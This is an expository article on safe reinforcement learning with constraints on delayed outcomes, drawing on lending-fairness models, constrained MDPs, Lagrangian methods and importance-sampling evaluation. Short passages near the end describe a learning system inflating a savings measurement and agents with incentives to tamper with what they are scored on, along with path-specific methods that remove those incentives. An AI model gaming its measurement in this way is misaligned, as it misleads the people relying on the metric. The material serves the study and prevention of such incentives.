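# Safe learning with constraints on the long-run consequences of policies

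## Why long-run effects need their own constraint

In safe learning, a branch of machine learning, algorithms must keep harm within stated limits while they improve some objective. Lenders, hospitals and schools use such algorithms to find rules for decisions about people. Some effects of those decisions appear within weeks, but others, such as a borrower's savings or a pupil's graduation, take years. A rule can do well on the early measurements and still make the later ones worse.

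### Policies, records and returns

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A lender's policy might approve an applicant with a credit score of 640 with probability 0.7 and refuse with probability 0.3. A rule that always gives the same action in the same situation is also a policy, with every probability equal to 0 or 1. A classifier, which is a program that sorts cases into categories such as "will repay" and "will default", becomes a policy when its outputs determine decisions.

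Organisations keep records of their decisions. A useful record includes the situation (such as what a lender knew about a loan applicant), the action, the probability with which the policy chose that action, and what happened afterwards. The behaviour policy is the one in use when the records were made. A candidate policy is a new one whose consequences somebody has to judge before it is used. A delayed outcome is a consequence that appears only long after the decision, such as an applicant's savings two years after applying for a loan.

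When one person faces a series of decisions, the outcome of interest is the return, which is the sum of the rewards or costs over the series, often with later ones discounted. Suppose a bank reviews a customer's credit limit each year, and the customer gains 100 in each of the first two years and loses 300 in the third. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, the return is 100 + 90 − 243 = −53. Over the first two years alone it is 190, so the policy would look beneficial if the evaluation ended there.

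### Accurate forecasts, bad consequences

Most classifiers learn by improving a score on individual predictions. A lending classifier, for example, is scored on how accurately it predicts whether each applicant will repay, not on whether the loan leaves the applicant better off.

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference in the notation of causal inference. Let Y(1) be the outcome a person would have with some action, such as a place on a support programme, and Y(0) the outcome the same person would have without it. A risk model estimates Y(0) or, more often, the outcome under the past mixture of decisions. The effect of acting is Y(1) − Y(0), but no record contains both outcomes for the same person. The people at highest risk may not be those the action helps most. The paper also describes cases from education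 in which prediction led to quite different results. A six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University found that an advising programme guided by student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points, while an observational study of Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System suggested little or no effect on pupils' success.

Using a prediction model can also cause harm that makes the model look better. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The centre trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only patients with good predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre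 now withholds treatment from the patients it would have helped. Those patients die sooner, as the model predicted, and the gap in survival between the two groups widens. The model's ability to tell survivors from non-survivors holds up or improves after the centre starts to use it, so a team that monitored only this measure would report a success.

The paper also proves, in the same simplified setting, that a model whose stated probabilities match observed frequencies both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions, because deploying it has changed nothing. A good intervention may make the model less accurate.

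### Fairness at the moment of decision

One response is to keep the predictive objective and add a constraint to protect the people affected. Research on lending has often used static fairness criteria, which are conditions on the decisions that the lender checks on the current population. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in each group. Equal opportunity requires each group to have the same approval rate among people who would repay (the true positive rate).

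An earlier paper with the same lead author as the study of prediction and intervention put these criteria to a test. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to a disadvantaged group's credit scores after a bank adopts them. Their model covers one round of lending to two groups, A and B, with A the disadvantaged one. Each applicant has a score x, and ρ(x) is the probability that an applicant with that score repays. Repayment earns the bank a profit and raises the borrower's score by c₊ points. Default costs the bank money and changes the score by c₋, a negative number. The expected change for a borrower with score x is

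Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)),

and the change in the group's average score is

Δμ = Σₓ p(x) s(x) Δ(x),

where p(x) is the share of the group with score x and s(x) is the probability that the bank approves them. Applicants whom the bank refuses keep the score they had. The group improves if Δμ is positive, stagnates if it is zero and declines if it is negative.

Liu and colleagues compare a bank that maximises profit alone with one that does so subject to demographic parity and one that does so subject to equal opportunity. In their credit experiment, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan.

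| Probability of repayment | Expected change in score | Bank's expected profit (repaid loan = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +52.5 | +0.5 |
| 0.8 | +30 | 0 |
| 0.7 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | −15 | −1.0 |

The profit-maximising bank lends only to borrowers whose probability of repayment is at least 0.8. Borrowers' scores rise on average as long as that probability is above two-thirds, so everyone the bank approves can expect a higher score, and profit maximisation cannot cause an expected decline in scores. This assumes that the repayment probability at which the bank breaks even is higher than the one at which borrowers start to gain on average. The assumption is plausible where a default costs the bank the principal and a repaid loan earns only interest. It would fail for a lender whose fees were high enough to make loans profitable at a repayment probability of 0.6, where borrowers' scores fall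 on average.

If the bank lowers its cut-off for group A, the first extra loans go to people between 0.8 and two-thirds, who cost the bank money but gain from the loan, so the group's average rises further than under profit maximisation. Below two-thirds, each further loan pulls the average down. As the cut-off keeps falling, the group becomes worse off than under profit maximisation, then stagnates, then declines. Liu and colleagues call the graph of average change in score against approval rate the outcome curve.

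The size of group A partly determines how far along the curve a fairness criterion moves it. Under demographic parity, the bank must choose one approval rate for both groups. If A is small, a rate that is too high for A costs the bank little, while a lower rate would lose it good business in B, so the bank sets the common rate close to the one that suits B. If that rate means approving too many of A's riskier applicants, A declines. For a middle range of group sizes, the common rate is lower and leaves A better off than profit maximisation would.

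Equal opportunity can overshoot in the same way. It can also err by making the bank lend less to A, which happens if the profit-maximising bank already approves a larger share of the good borrowers in A than in B. Neither criterion is safer in general. The paper identifies a class of cases where demographic parity causes decline and equal opportunity does not, and reports that the reverse also occurs.

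The credit experiment used 301,536 TransUnion TransRisk scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, for Black and white non-Hispanic Americans, with population shares of 18% and 82%. Default meant falling at least 90 days behind on a debt within the following 18 to 24 months. When a default lost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the Black group's average score, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation raised it by similar amounts. When the loss was ten times the profit, none of the three rules lowered the average. At that ratio, the bank needs a repayment probability of about 0.91 to break even, so its lending threshold starts higher, and the fairness criteria don't lower it far enough to reduce the group's average score.

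The figures of 75 and 150 points are assumptions, because the data recorded scores and later defaults but not how a loan changed a borrower's score. The experiment shows that a criterion designed to protect a group can lower its scores under ordinary-looking conditions, so the criterion cannot be treated as a stand-in for the group's welfare. The experiment does not measure how often this happens in practice. Errors in the scores also weaken the case against fairness criteria. If the bank systematically underrates group A, it lends too little to begin with, and the range in which the criteria cause decline shrinks.

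### Constraining the outcome itself

Liu and colleagues suggest dropping the proxy and having the bank choose the policy that raises group A's average score the most, subject to a cap on lost profit. In their model, the best policy is again a cut-off, at the top of the outcome curve or as near to it as the cap allows. The loss may be small. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) proves that, in its own model of selection, simple policies that put score improvement first give up little utility.

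Later experiments mostly support constraining the outcome. Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, trained lending policies over many rounds in a simulator. A lender under equal opportunity met its criterion early and then behaved like a profit maximiser, and between 15 and 26% of each group never received a loan. When the training penalised the gap in wealth between the groups, the gap closed and the lender kept two-thirds of the maximum profit. The simulator favours this second approach, though, because a borrower who defaults loses no wealth. A loan can therefore never hurt anyone, and the over-lending that causes decline in the 2018 model cannot arise.

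Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a policy. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the 2003 credit data to evaluate each policy on applicants after its own decisions have affected them. If the bank counts only the costs of loans it makes, a fairer policy can be better for the bank and no worse on fairness, because a marginal borrower who repays is a safer customer next time. If the bank counts forecasting errors, it can also gain from defaults, because a borrower whose score has collapsed is easy to refuse correctly.

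All this assumes that someone knows how decisions affect outcomes. The bank in the 2018 model knows the distribution of scores, the chance of repayment at each score and, most importantly, the function Δ. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm, ELF, that does not require knowing Δ. It uses records of past decisions and their delayed outcomes to judge a new policy.

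Lenders can produce such records. Karlan and Zinman, in *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* (2011), worked with First Macro Bank, which made three-month loans of about $220 to small traders around Manila at an annual interest rate of roughly 60%. Scoring software randomly approved or rejected 1,601 borderline applicants, with an approval probability of 0.60 or 0.85 depending on their score. Surveyors interviewed 1,113 of them, nearly all between 11 and 22 months later. The bank wrote off 7.4% of the loans, but the survey also measured effects that repayment figures don't capture, and whether the loans did good depends on which effects one counts. Refused households averaged 1.38 businesses and 0.88 paid employees, while approved households had about 0.10 fewer businesses and 0.27 fewer paid employees. Approved households also had slightly lower well-being, though the statistical evidence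 for this was weaker. However, they coped better with risk and found it easier to borrow informally.

### A lender with one decision to make

In a much smaller example, a lender has approved applicants from group A with probability 0.5. Two years after each decision, it records a 1 if the applicant's savings have grown and a 0 otherwise. The probability of a 1 is 0.6 after approval and 0.4 after refusal. The lender is considering a candidate policy that approves with probability 0.8. It will accept the policy only if the average outcome in group A is at least the threshold, τ = 0.50.

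With all the probabilities in hand the answer takes one line:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56.

The candidate is acceptable by a margin of 0.06. The behaviour policy has a true average of 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.50, which equals the threshold.

The lender knows its own approval probabilities, 0.5 under the behaviour policy and 0.8 under the candidate. It does not know the outcome probabilities, 0.6 after approval and 0.4 after refusal, so it cannot calculate the candidate's average of 0.56. The overall average in its records is not enough to work this out. If loans did harm and the two outcome probabilities were swapped, the behaviour policy would still average 0.50, but the candidate would average 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44 and fail. A forecast of repayment could be equally accurate in both cases.

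Comparing approved applicants with refused ones distinguishes the two worlds if there are enough records, but small samples can mislead. With ten approvals and ten refusals, and loans that do help, the refused applicants will do at least as well as the approved ones about one time in four. The lender could instead adopt the candidate policy and measure applicants' savings two years later, but by then a bad policy would already have harmed them.

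So the lender has to work from the records. It first writes the savings requirement as a constraint on the policy. It then uses data collected under a different policy to estimate what a candidate policy would achieve, and turns the estimate into a bound that holds with a stated probability. Next, it chooses a candidate, tests it on records not used to choose it, and does not adopt it if the test fails. Finally, it checks what could invalidate the result, including whether applicants might respond differently once the new policy is in force.

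## Writing a long-run effect as a constraint

The lender requires average savings outcomes in group A to reach 0.50. For a learning algorithm to use this requirement, the lender must write it as a constraint function g, which assigns each policy a number that is zero or below exactly when the policy is acceptable. To write g, the lender chooses an outcome, the people it covers, a period, a threshold and a way to summarise many outcomes in one number. A poor choice of any of these can allow a harmful policy to satisfy the constraint.

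### Outcome, people and period

The lender must be able to observe the outcome and express it as a number. Weber and colleagues suggest an applicant's savings rate or debt-to-income ratio two years after the decision. The lender in the example records only whether savings have grown, so a gain of 10 counts as much as a gain of 10,000, and a loss of any size counts as 0. A policy that helped many applicants slightly and ruined a few could therefore satisfy the constraint.

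The next choice is which group the constraint covers. Suppose group A makes up 20% of applicants, and a new policy lowers its average outcome from 0.50 to 0.40 while raising everyone else's from 0.50 to 0.55. The average over all applicants rises to 0.52. This policy would satisfy a constraint on the overall average, so a lender that wants to protect A needs a constraint for A alone, and probably one for each other group too. In an experiment built on data about young people leaving foster care, Weber and colleagues set one constraint for Black youth and one for White youth, each with a failure probability of 0.1.

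Who belongs to the group must not depend on the policy's decisions. If the lender measured savings only among the applicants it approved, it could raise the average by refusing everyone whose savings were unlikely to grow, without improving anyone's finances.

Another option is to limit the gap between groups. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, a policy is fair if the two groups' average scores after the decisions differ by at most α. A lender could meet this limit by making bad loans to the better-off group, which would lower its scores. A limit on the gap may therefore also need a minimum average score for each group.

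The period affects how much profit a constraint takes from the lender, as well as how much protection it gives. The same paper proves that if the gap must close in a single round of decisions, the lender can lose nearly all its profit as α approaches zero, even when the two groups have almost identical score distributions. The earlier result, that the lender loses little profit by putting score improvement first, holds only over many rounds.

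### Threshold

For the example, the constraint function is

g(π) = τ − E[outcome | group A],

where π is the policy and E[outcome | group A] is the average outcome in group A if the lender uses π. The candidate policy has g = 0.50 − 0.56 = −0.06, so it is acceptable. More generally, a policy that approves with probability q gives an average of 0.4 + 0.2q, which reaches 0.50 when q is at least 0.5.

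The threshold τ can be a fixed level or the current policy's average, which Weber and colleagues use in their lending example. The two are equal for this lender. A comparison with the current policy only rules out decline. If group A averaged only 0.30 today, a policy that kept it at 0.30 would pass. A fixed level can require improvement, but it may be too high for any policy to reach. With τ = 0.65, no policy would be acceptable here, because approving every applicant gives only 0.60.

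The current policy's average is also an estimate. Calculated from 100 records, it has a standard error of 0.05, so the lender could easily arrive at a τ of 0.45 or 0.55. The lender would have to approve at least 25% of applicants to meet a τ of 0.45 and at least 75% to meet a τ of 0.55. To show that a new policy is no worse than the current one, the lender has to allow for error in both averages.

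### Averages, discounted sums and long-run rates

The formula above uses a conditional average, which suits one decision followed by one outcome. Like any average, it can hide severe losses for a few people. Limits on tail measures address this problem, for example a limit on conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome among a stated worst fraction of cases.

Other problems involve a series of decisions, with a cost at each step. If a bank adjusts a customer's credit limit again and again, the cost cₜ at step t might be 1 when the customer misses a payment and 0 otherwise. A limit on the discounted cumulative cost is

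g(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗcₜ] − d,

where γ is the discount factor, d is the budget, and the expectation assumes that the bank follows π. The choice of γ determines how much later harm counts.

| Step at which the harm occurs | Weight if γ = 0.99 | Weight if γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

Suppose a policy does no harm until step 500 and then does one unit of harm at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, that harm adds 0.66 to the discounted total, less than a single unit of harm at the first step would add.

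The effect of a discount factor of 0.99 depends on the length of a time step. If the bank decides monthly, a cost two years away has a weight of 0.79. If it decides daily, the weight is 0.0007, and the bank would need a discount factor of about 0.99905 to raise it to 0.5.

Discounting profit quickly and harm slowly can make the problem much harder to solve. The essay *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) cites a proof that, with many constraints, each with a different discount factor, even deciding whether any policy satisfies them all is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case.

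The alternative is to limit the long-run average cost:

g(π) = lim (1/T) E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}] − d, as T grows without limit.

Here d is an allowed cost per step. Permanent harm that starts at step 500 now counts in full, but harm that lasts for the first 500 steps and then stops is not counted at all, even though it affected the people who were customers at the time. A plain sum over a stated number of years avoids both distortions, but it ignores everything after the last year.

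Multiplying a discounted total cost by 1 − γ gives a cost per step, which can be compared with the long-run average. Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, show that the two differ by at most (1 − γ)H, where H measures how far the starting state can shift the total cost from what the long-run average would predict. For costs between 0 and 1 and H = 10, the difference is at most 0.1 with γ = 0.99 and 0.01 with γ = 0.999. If one early decision affects costs for hundreds of steps, as a default on a credit record might, H is large, and a limit on the discounted cost can allow quite different policies from a limit on the long-run average.

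### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is a model of sequential decisions in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. For the bank, a state could consist of a customer's income, debts and payment record. Each state and action has a reward, such as the bank's profit. A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more costs, each with its own limit:

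maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d,

where V_r is the expected return in rewards and V_c the expected return in costs.

Keeping reward and cost separate prevents an algorithm from exceeding the harm budget to gain a higher reward. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses a discounted budget of this kind to keep a robot safe while it learns. Before each action, the algorithm adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the future cost of taking that action and then following a cautious policy. If the sum reaches d, the robot follows the cautious policy instead. With probability at least 1 − δ, every episode of learning stays within the budget, provided that the cautious policy is safe and the learned model's error estimates are sound.

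When the transition probabilities are known, a linear program can solve the constrained problem exactly. The trick is to search over state-action frequencies, which record how often each combination of state and action occurs under a policy. With discounting, the frequency of action a in state s is

x(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

These frequencies add up to 1. A policy's return is a complicated function of its action probabilities, but it is a simple weighted sum of the frequencies. The program is

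maximise Σ x(s,a) r(s,a)

subject to Σ x(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ (1 − γ)d,

Σₐ x(s,a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′,a′) P(s | s′,a′) for every state s,

and x(s,a) ≥ 0.

Here μ(s) is the probability of starting in state s, and P(s | s′,a′) is the probability of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. The equation for each state requires the time spent there to equal the time due to starting there plus the time due to transitions into it. Dividing x(s,a) by the total frequency of state s gives the policy's probability of taking action a in that state.

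With a cost limit, the best policy can depend on the starting probabilities, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process has a policy that is best from every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which the best acceptable policy changes with the share of cases that start in each state. A bank that solved the program for last year's customers could therefore exceed the limit with this year's, even if every customer behaved as the model predicts.

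Real problems often have too many states for a linear program, or unknown transition probabilities. The usual alternative is the Lagrangian method, which moves the limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ(V_c(π) − d).

The multiplier λ, which is zero or above, is the amount by which L falls for each additional unit of cost. For a fixed λ, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the policy that maximizes L. This maximum is at least the best reward achievable within the limit. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes the maximum, and the duality gap is any remaining difference between it and that best reward.

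*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). The proof uses state-action frequencies. Suppose one policy earns 10 at a cost of 2 and another earns 20 at a cost of 4. The average of their frequencies belongs to a third policy, which earns 15 at a cost of 3. Because such a policy always exists, the best reward is a concave function of the cost limit (its graph never bends upwards). Together with Slater's condition, this makes the gap zero.

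Three qualifications matter for long-run constraints.

- **Approximate policies.** The proof covers all possible policies, but a neural network represents only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, its state-action frequencies may still be off by ε/(1 − γ). That is 100ε for γ = 0.99 and 1,000ε for γ = 0.999.
- **Uncertain models.** If the limit must hold for a whole range of possible transition probabilities, the gap need not be zero. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example with a positive gap, which disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.
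- **Thin margins.** Let ζ be the amount by which the safest policy clears the limit. Wei and colleagues compare learning a policy that may exceed a long-run average limit slightly with learning one that must respect it exactly. The strict version multiplies the data requirement by roughly 1/ζ², or 100 times for a margin of 0.1. They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid this factor.

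### Why a fixed penalty is not equivalent

Even when the duality gap is zero, a bank can't just find the right λ once, subtract λ times the cost from the reward, and ignore the constraint. For example, suppose action a has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, action b has a reward and cost of 0, and the average cost may be at most 0.3. A policy that takes action a with probability p has an average reward of p and an average cost of p, so the best acceptable policy takes action a 30% of the time.

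| Penalty λ per unit of cost | Value of a after the penalty | Value of b | Best policy | Its average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | always a | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | any policy | anything from 0 to 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | always b | 0 |

No penalty λ makes the policy that takes a 30% of the time the only maximizer of the Lagrangian, which here is p(1 − λ) + 0.3λ. Its maximum over p is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.3, the reward of the best acceptable policy. The duality gap is therefore zero and the multiplier is correct, but at λ = 1 the Lagrangian is 0.3 for every p, so maximizing it does not favor p = 0.3 over p = 1.

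*ReLOAD* (2023) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the mistake of replacing a constraint with a fixed penalty on the reward. Solving a constrained Markov decision process may require a policy that randomises. Adding a fixed penalty turns the problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a best policy that never randomises. A fixed penalty does work when the limit is so strict or so loose that one of the two objectives dominates.

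People may object to randomisation because two identical applicants could get different answers, and a lender would struggle to explain why. But *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows that the best non-random policy can be as bad as the worst policy overall, and that finding out whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard. The problem may be milder in lending. In the one-round model of *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, some optimal fair policy uses a cut-off for each group and randomises only among people exactly at the cut-off.

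How a policy randomises also matters to the people affected. Wei and colleagues show that with a single limit on the long-run average, it is enough to choose randomly between two non-random policies at the start and follow the chosen one for ever. In the small example, that could mean that 30% of customers receive action a every time and bear a cost of 1 at each step, while the rest bear none. If the bank instead randomises at each decision, every customer's long-run average cost is 0.3. Both schemes satisfy the same limit on expected cost.

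Instead of fixing the penalty, an algorithm can keep adjusting it:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (average cost in the last period − limit)),

where η is a step size. With η = 0.1 in the small example, λ rises by 0.07 after each period of always taking a and falls by 0.03 after each period of always taking b. It hovers around 1, and the rises and falls cancel if the policy is "always a" in 30% of the periods. The long-run average is right, although the policy is wrong in every single period.

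Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this switching works in general. If the penalty keeps adjusting while the system is in use, the long-run averages satisfy the limits with probability 1, and the reward is close to the best possible. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. A fixed penalty sends it to one region permanently, keeps it in the middle for half the time, or leaves it indifferent. With an adjusting penalty, it alternates and meets both targets on average.

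The guarantee applies to the sequence of policies as a whole, so a bank that trained in this way, stopped, and deployed the last policy could end up with "always a". The proposed remedy is to treat λ as part of the state, so that the policy learns what to do at each value of λ, and to keep updating λ during use. This suits a robot that measures its costs within seconds, but a lender that measures savings two years after each loan could correct its penalty only long after the harm.

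### Separating the decisions from earlier differences

Constraints on group outcomes raise another difficulty, because groups may differ for reasons unrelated to the lender. Suppose that savings in group A grow with probability 0.40 after refusal and 0.60 after approval, and that the probabilities in group B are 0.55 and 0.75. If the lender refused everyone, the averages would be 0.40 for A and 0.55 for B, a gap of 0.15. If the lender approves both groups with probability 0.8, each average rises by 0.16, to 0.56 and 0.71, and the gap is still 0.15.

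Requiring equal averages would hold the lender responsible for the whole gap. The lender could comply by approving everyone in A and only a quarter of B, which would bring both groups to 0.60, a gain of 0.04 for A and a loss of 0.11 for B. The original policy would satisfy a constraint on the effect of the decisions, but the old inequality would remain. The right choice of constraint depends on what a lender owes people, which statistics cannot settle. The formula should make that choice explicit.

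Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, extend this kind of accounting to repeated decisions. They add up each person's changes in qualification, such as a credit score, over the whole series. A policy has "qualification gain parity" if the expected total gain is the same in both groups. They then split each group's gain with the help of two imaginary policies. One refuses everyone at every step. Under the other, people move between states as they would under the real policy, but the gain at each step is what a refusal would have given. The total then has three parts:

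- the direct effect, which is the real policy's gain minus that of the second imaginary policy;
- the delayed effect, which is the second imaginary policy's gain minus that of refusing everyone;
- the gain under refusing everyone, which Lear and Zhang call spurious because the policy did not cause it.

In the single-decision example, A's 0.56 consists of a direct effect of 0.16 and a spurious part of 0.40. With repeated loans, an early approval could have a delayed effect by putting the borrower in a state where savings grow faster even without another loan.

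Qualification gain parity covers all three parts, so the split shows where a gap in gains comes from but exempts no part of it. Equal gains leave the groups' initial difference in qualifications unchanged, so Lear and Zhang offer a second version that adds this difference to the total and aims for equal levels. This version assumes that no hidden factor influences both group membership and qualifications.

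The experiments simulated lending, with repayment probabilities learned from Home Credit and Lending Club data. The method reduced the gap in gains more than each of three comparison methods did. Training changed the direct effect more than the delayed one, which suggests that the long-run part of a disparity is harder to change.

Their method subtracts a fixed multiple of the squared gap from the objective. Squaring the gap avoids the all-or-nothing choice in the table above, but a fixed multiple does not guarantee parity. In the example with actions a and b, subtracting β(p − 0.3)² from the reward leads to p = 0.3 + 1/(2β). With β = 10, the policy takes action a 35% of the time, and no finite β brings it down to the 30% target.

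### Influencing the measurement

A policy can also satisfy a constraint by changing the measurement. Suppose the lender's algorithm chooses repayment dates as well as approvals, and the lender checks savings balances exactly two years after each loan. Payment holidays just before that date would raise balances for a month and leave borrowers no better off. If such schedules are associated with higher measured savings in the records, an algorithm searching for acceptable policies will tend to pick them, even if nobody intends it to. Checking balances on a random date would prevent this, but might not prevent other ways of inflating the measurement.

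*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a diagram to find where such incentives arise. Arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. A learning system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that variable, to the quantity it is trained to maximise. Training a policy to improve savings in two years' time creates such paths on purpose, and the savings check lies on them.

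One response is to shorten the paths. *MONA* (2025) proves that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has a control incentive over every later state and reward. An agent that maximises only its immediate reward and an overseer's immediate approval has no such incentive over later steps. It would gain nothing by tampering with a savings check two years away or by improving savings two years away, so the overseer would have to supply all the foresight.

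Farquhar and colleagues instead block selected paths, so that the system earns no credit for results it achieves through parts of the world they call "delicate". A part is delicate if it is hard to define a good reward for it and easy to do damage by deliberately manipulating it. People's political beliefs are one of their examples. During training, their method calculates the reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would under some default behaviour. To estimate that development, the designer can simulate a trusted policy, use a rule for how the delicate part normally changes, or freeze it at its present value.

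In their simplest test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and gets 10. When the person's position is treated as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent does take the short path.

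A second test used a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Treating their preferences as delicate slowed the drift in them but did not stop it, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing an incentive protects people only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to damage it.

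The lender would most naturally treat the measurement process as delicate: the timing of the check, who responds to it and what else happens that month. Extending the label to borrowers would be risky. If the lender treated their financial confidence as delicate, a policy that reduced savings by destroying that confidence would satisfy the constraint, because the calculation would leave out harm along that path. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, so a lender making repeated decisions would need a simulator or further causal assumptions to calculate them.

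## Estimating the effects of a policy that has not been used

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under the behaviour policy to estimate the effects of the candidate policy. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records of actions that the candidate policy would take more often than the behaviour policy did, and less weight to records of actions it would take less often.

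### Reweighting one decision

Write π_b for the behaviour policy and π_c for the candidate. Let p(s) be the share of applicants in situation s, and m(s,a) the average outcome after action a in that situation. The candidate's average outcome is

V(π_c) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ π_c(a|s) m(s,a).

Multiplying and dividing each term by π_b(a|s) changes nothing:

V(π_c) = Σₛ p(s) Σₐ π_b(a|s) × [π_c(a|s) / π_b(a|s)] × m(s,a).

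The product p(s)π_b(a|s) is the frequency with which situation s and action a occur together in the records. The whole expression is therefore the expected value of wY for a recorded decision, where Y is the outcome and

w = π_c(a|s) / π_b(a|s)

is the importance weight. It follows that the average of wY over any number of records has an expected value of exactly V(π_c), which makes it an unbiased estimate.

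The proof assumes support and stationarity. Support means that the behaviour policy sometimes takes every action that the candidate might take, which is necessary because the proof divides by π_b(a|s). Stationarity means that p and m are the same for both policies, so the same kinds of people must apply and must respond to each action as they did before. A later section deals with cases where stationarity fails.

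The lender's behaviour policy approves with probability 0.5 and its candidate with probability 0.8, so an approval has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and a refusal a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In 100 typical records, savings grow for 30 of the 50 approved applicants and 20 of the 50 refused ones. The estimate is

(30 × 1.6 + 20 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.56,

which is the candidate's true average. If loans did harm and the two counts were swapped, the same calculation would give (20 × 1.6 + 30 × 0.4) / 100 = 0.44.

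Real samples vary around these typical counts, and reweighting makes the estimate vary more. With 100 records, its standard error is 0.070, compared with 0.050 if the lender had collected the records under the candidate.

Without support, the estimate is wrong on average. Suppose the old policy refused everyone. Each refusal has a weight of 0.2/1 = 0.2, there are no approvals to reweight, and the expected estimate is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 instead of 0.56. Thomas (2015) proves in *Safe Reinforcement Learning* that when outcomes cannot be negative, missing support can only lower the expected estimate. An underestimate is cautious for a benefit such as savings growth, but not for a harm. If the lender instead estimated how often savings fail to grow, its expected estimate would be 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, when the true figure is 0.44.

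### Sequences of decisions

Now suppose the lender makes a series of decisions about each customer. The record of one customer is a trajectory of situations and actions, and its probability under a policy π is

μ(s₁) π(a₁|s₁) P(s₂|s₁,a₁) π(a₂|s₂) P(s₃|s₂,a₂) …

The lender does not know the starting probabilities μ or the transition probabilities P. But they are the same under both policies, so they cancel when it divides the trajectory's probability under the candidate by its probability under the behaviour policy. What remains is a product of known ratios:

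w = [π_c(a₁|s₁)/π_b(a₁|s₁)] × [π_c(a₂|s₂)/π_b(a₂|s₂)] × …

Multiplying each customer's return by this weight and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate, by the same argument as for one decision. Thomas shows that the cancellation holds even if the recorded situation is only part of what determines the customer's future, as long as both policies base their decisions on the recorded part.

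Products of many ratios vary enormously. In the lending example, the mean weight is always 1, but the mean squared weight is 0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36 for one decision and 1.36ᴴ for H decisions. Dividing the number of records by the mean squared weight gives the effective sample size, which is roughly how many records from the candidate itself would be equally informative.

| Decisions per customer | Mean squared weight | Largest possible weight | Effective sample size of 10,000 records |
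|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 1.6 | 7,353 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 110 | 462 |
| 20 | 469 | 12,089 | 21 |
| 50 | 4.8 million | 16 billion | 0.002 |

After 20 decisions, a customer with ten approvals and ten refusals has a weight of about 0.01. A customer with 20 approvals has a weight of 12,089, but only about one customer in a million has such a record. The estimate is right on average because a few huge weights offset many tiny ones. Most samples contain none of the huge weights, so they give an estimate that is too low.

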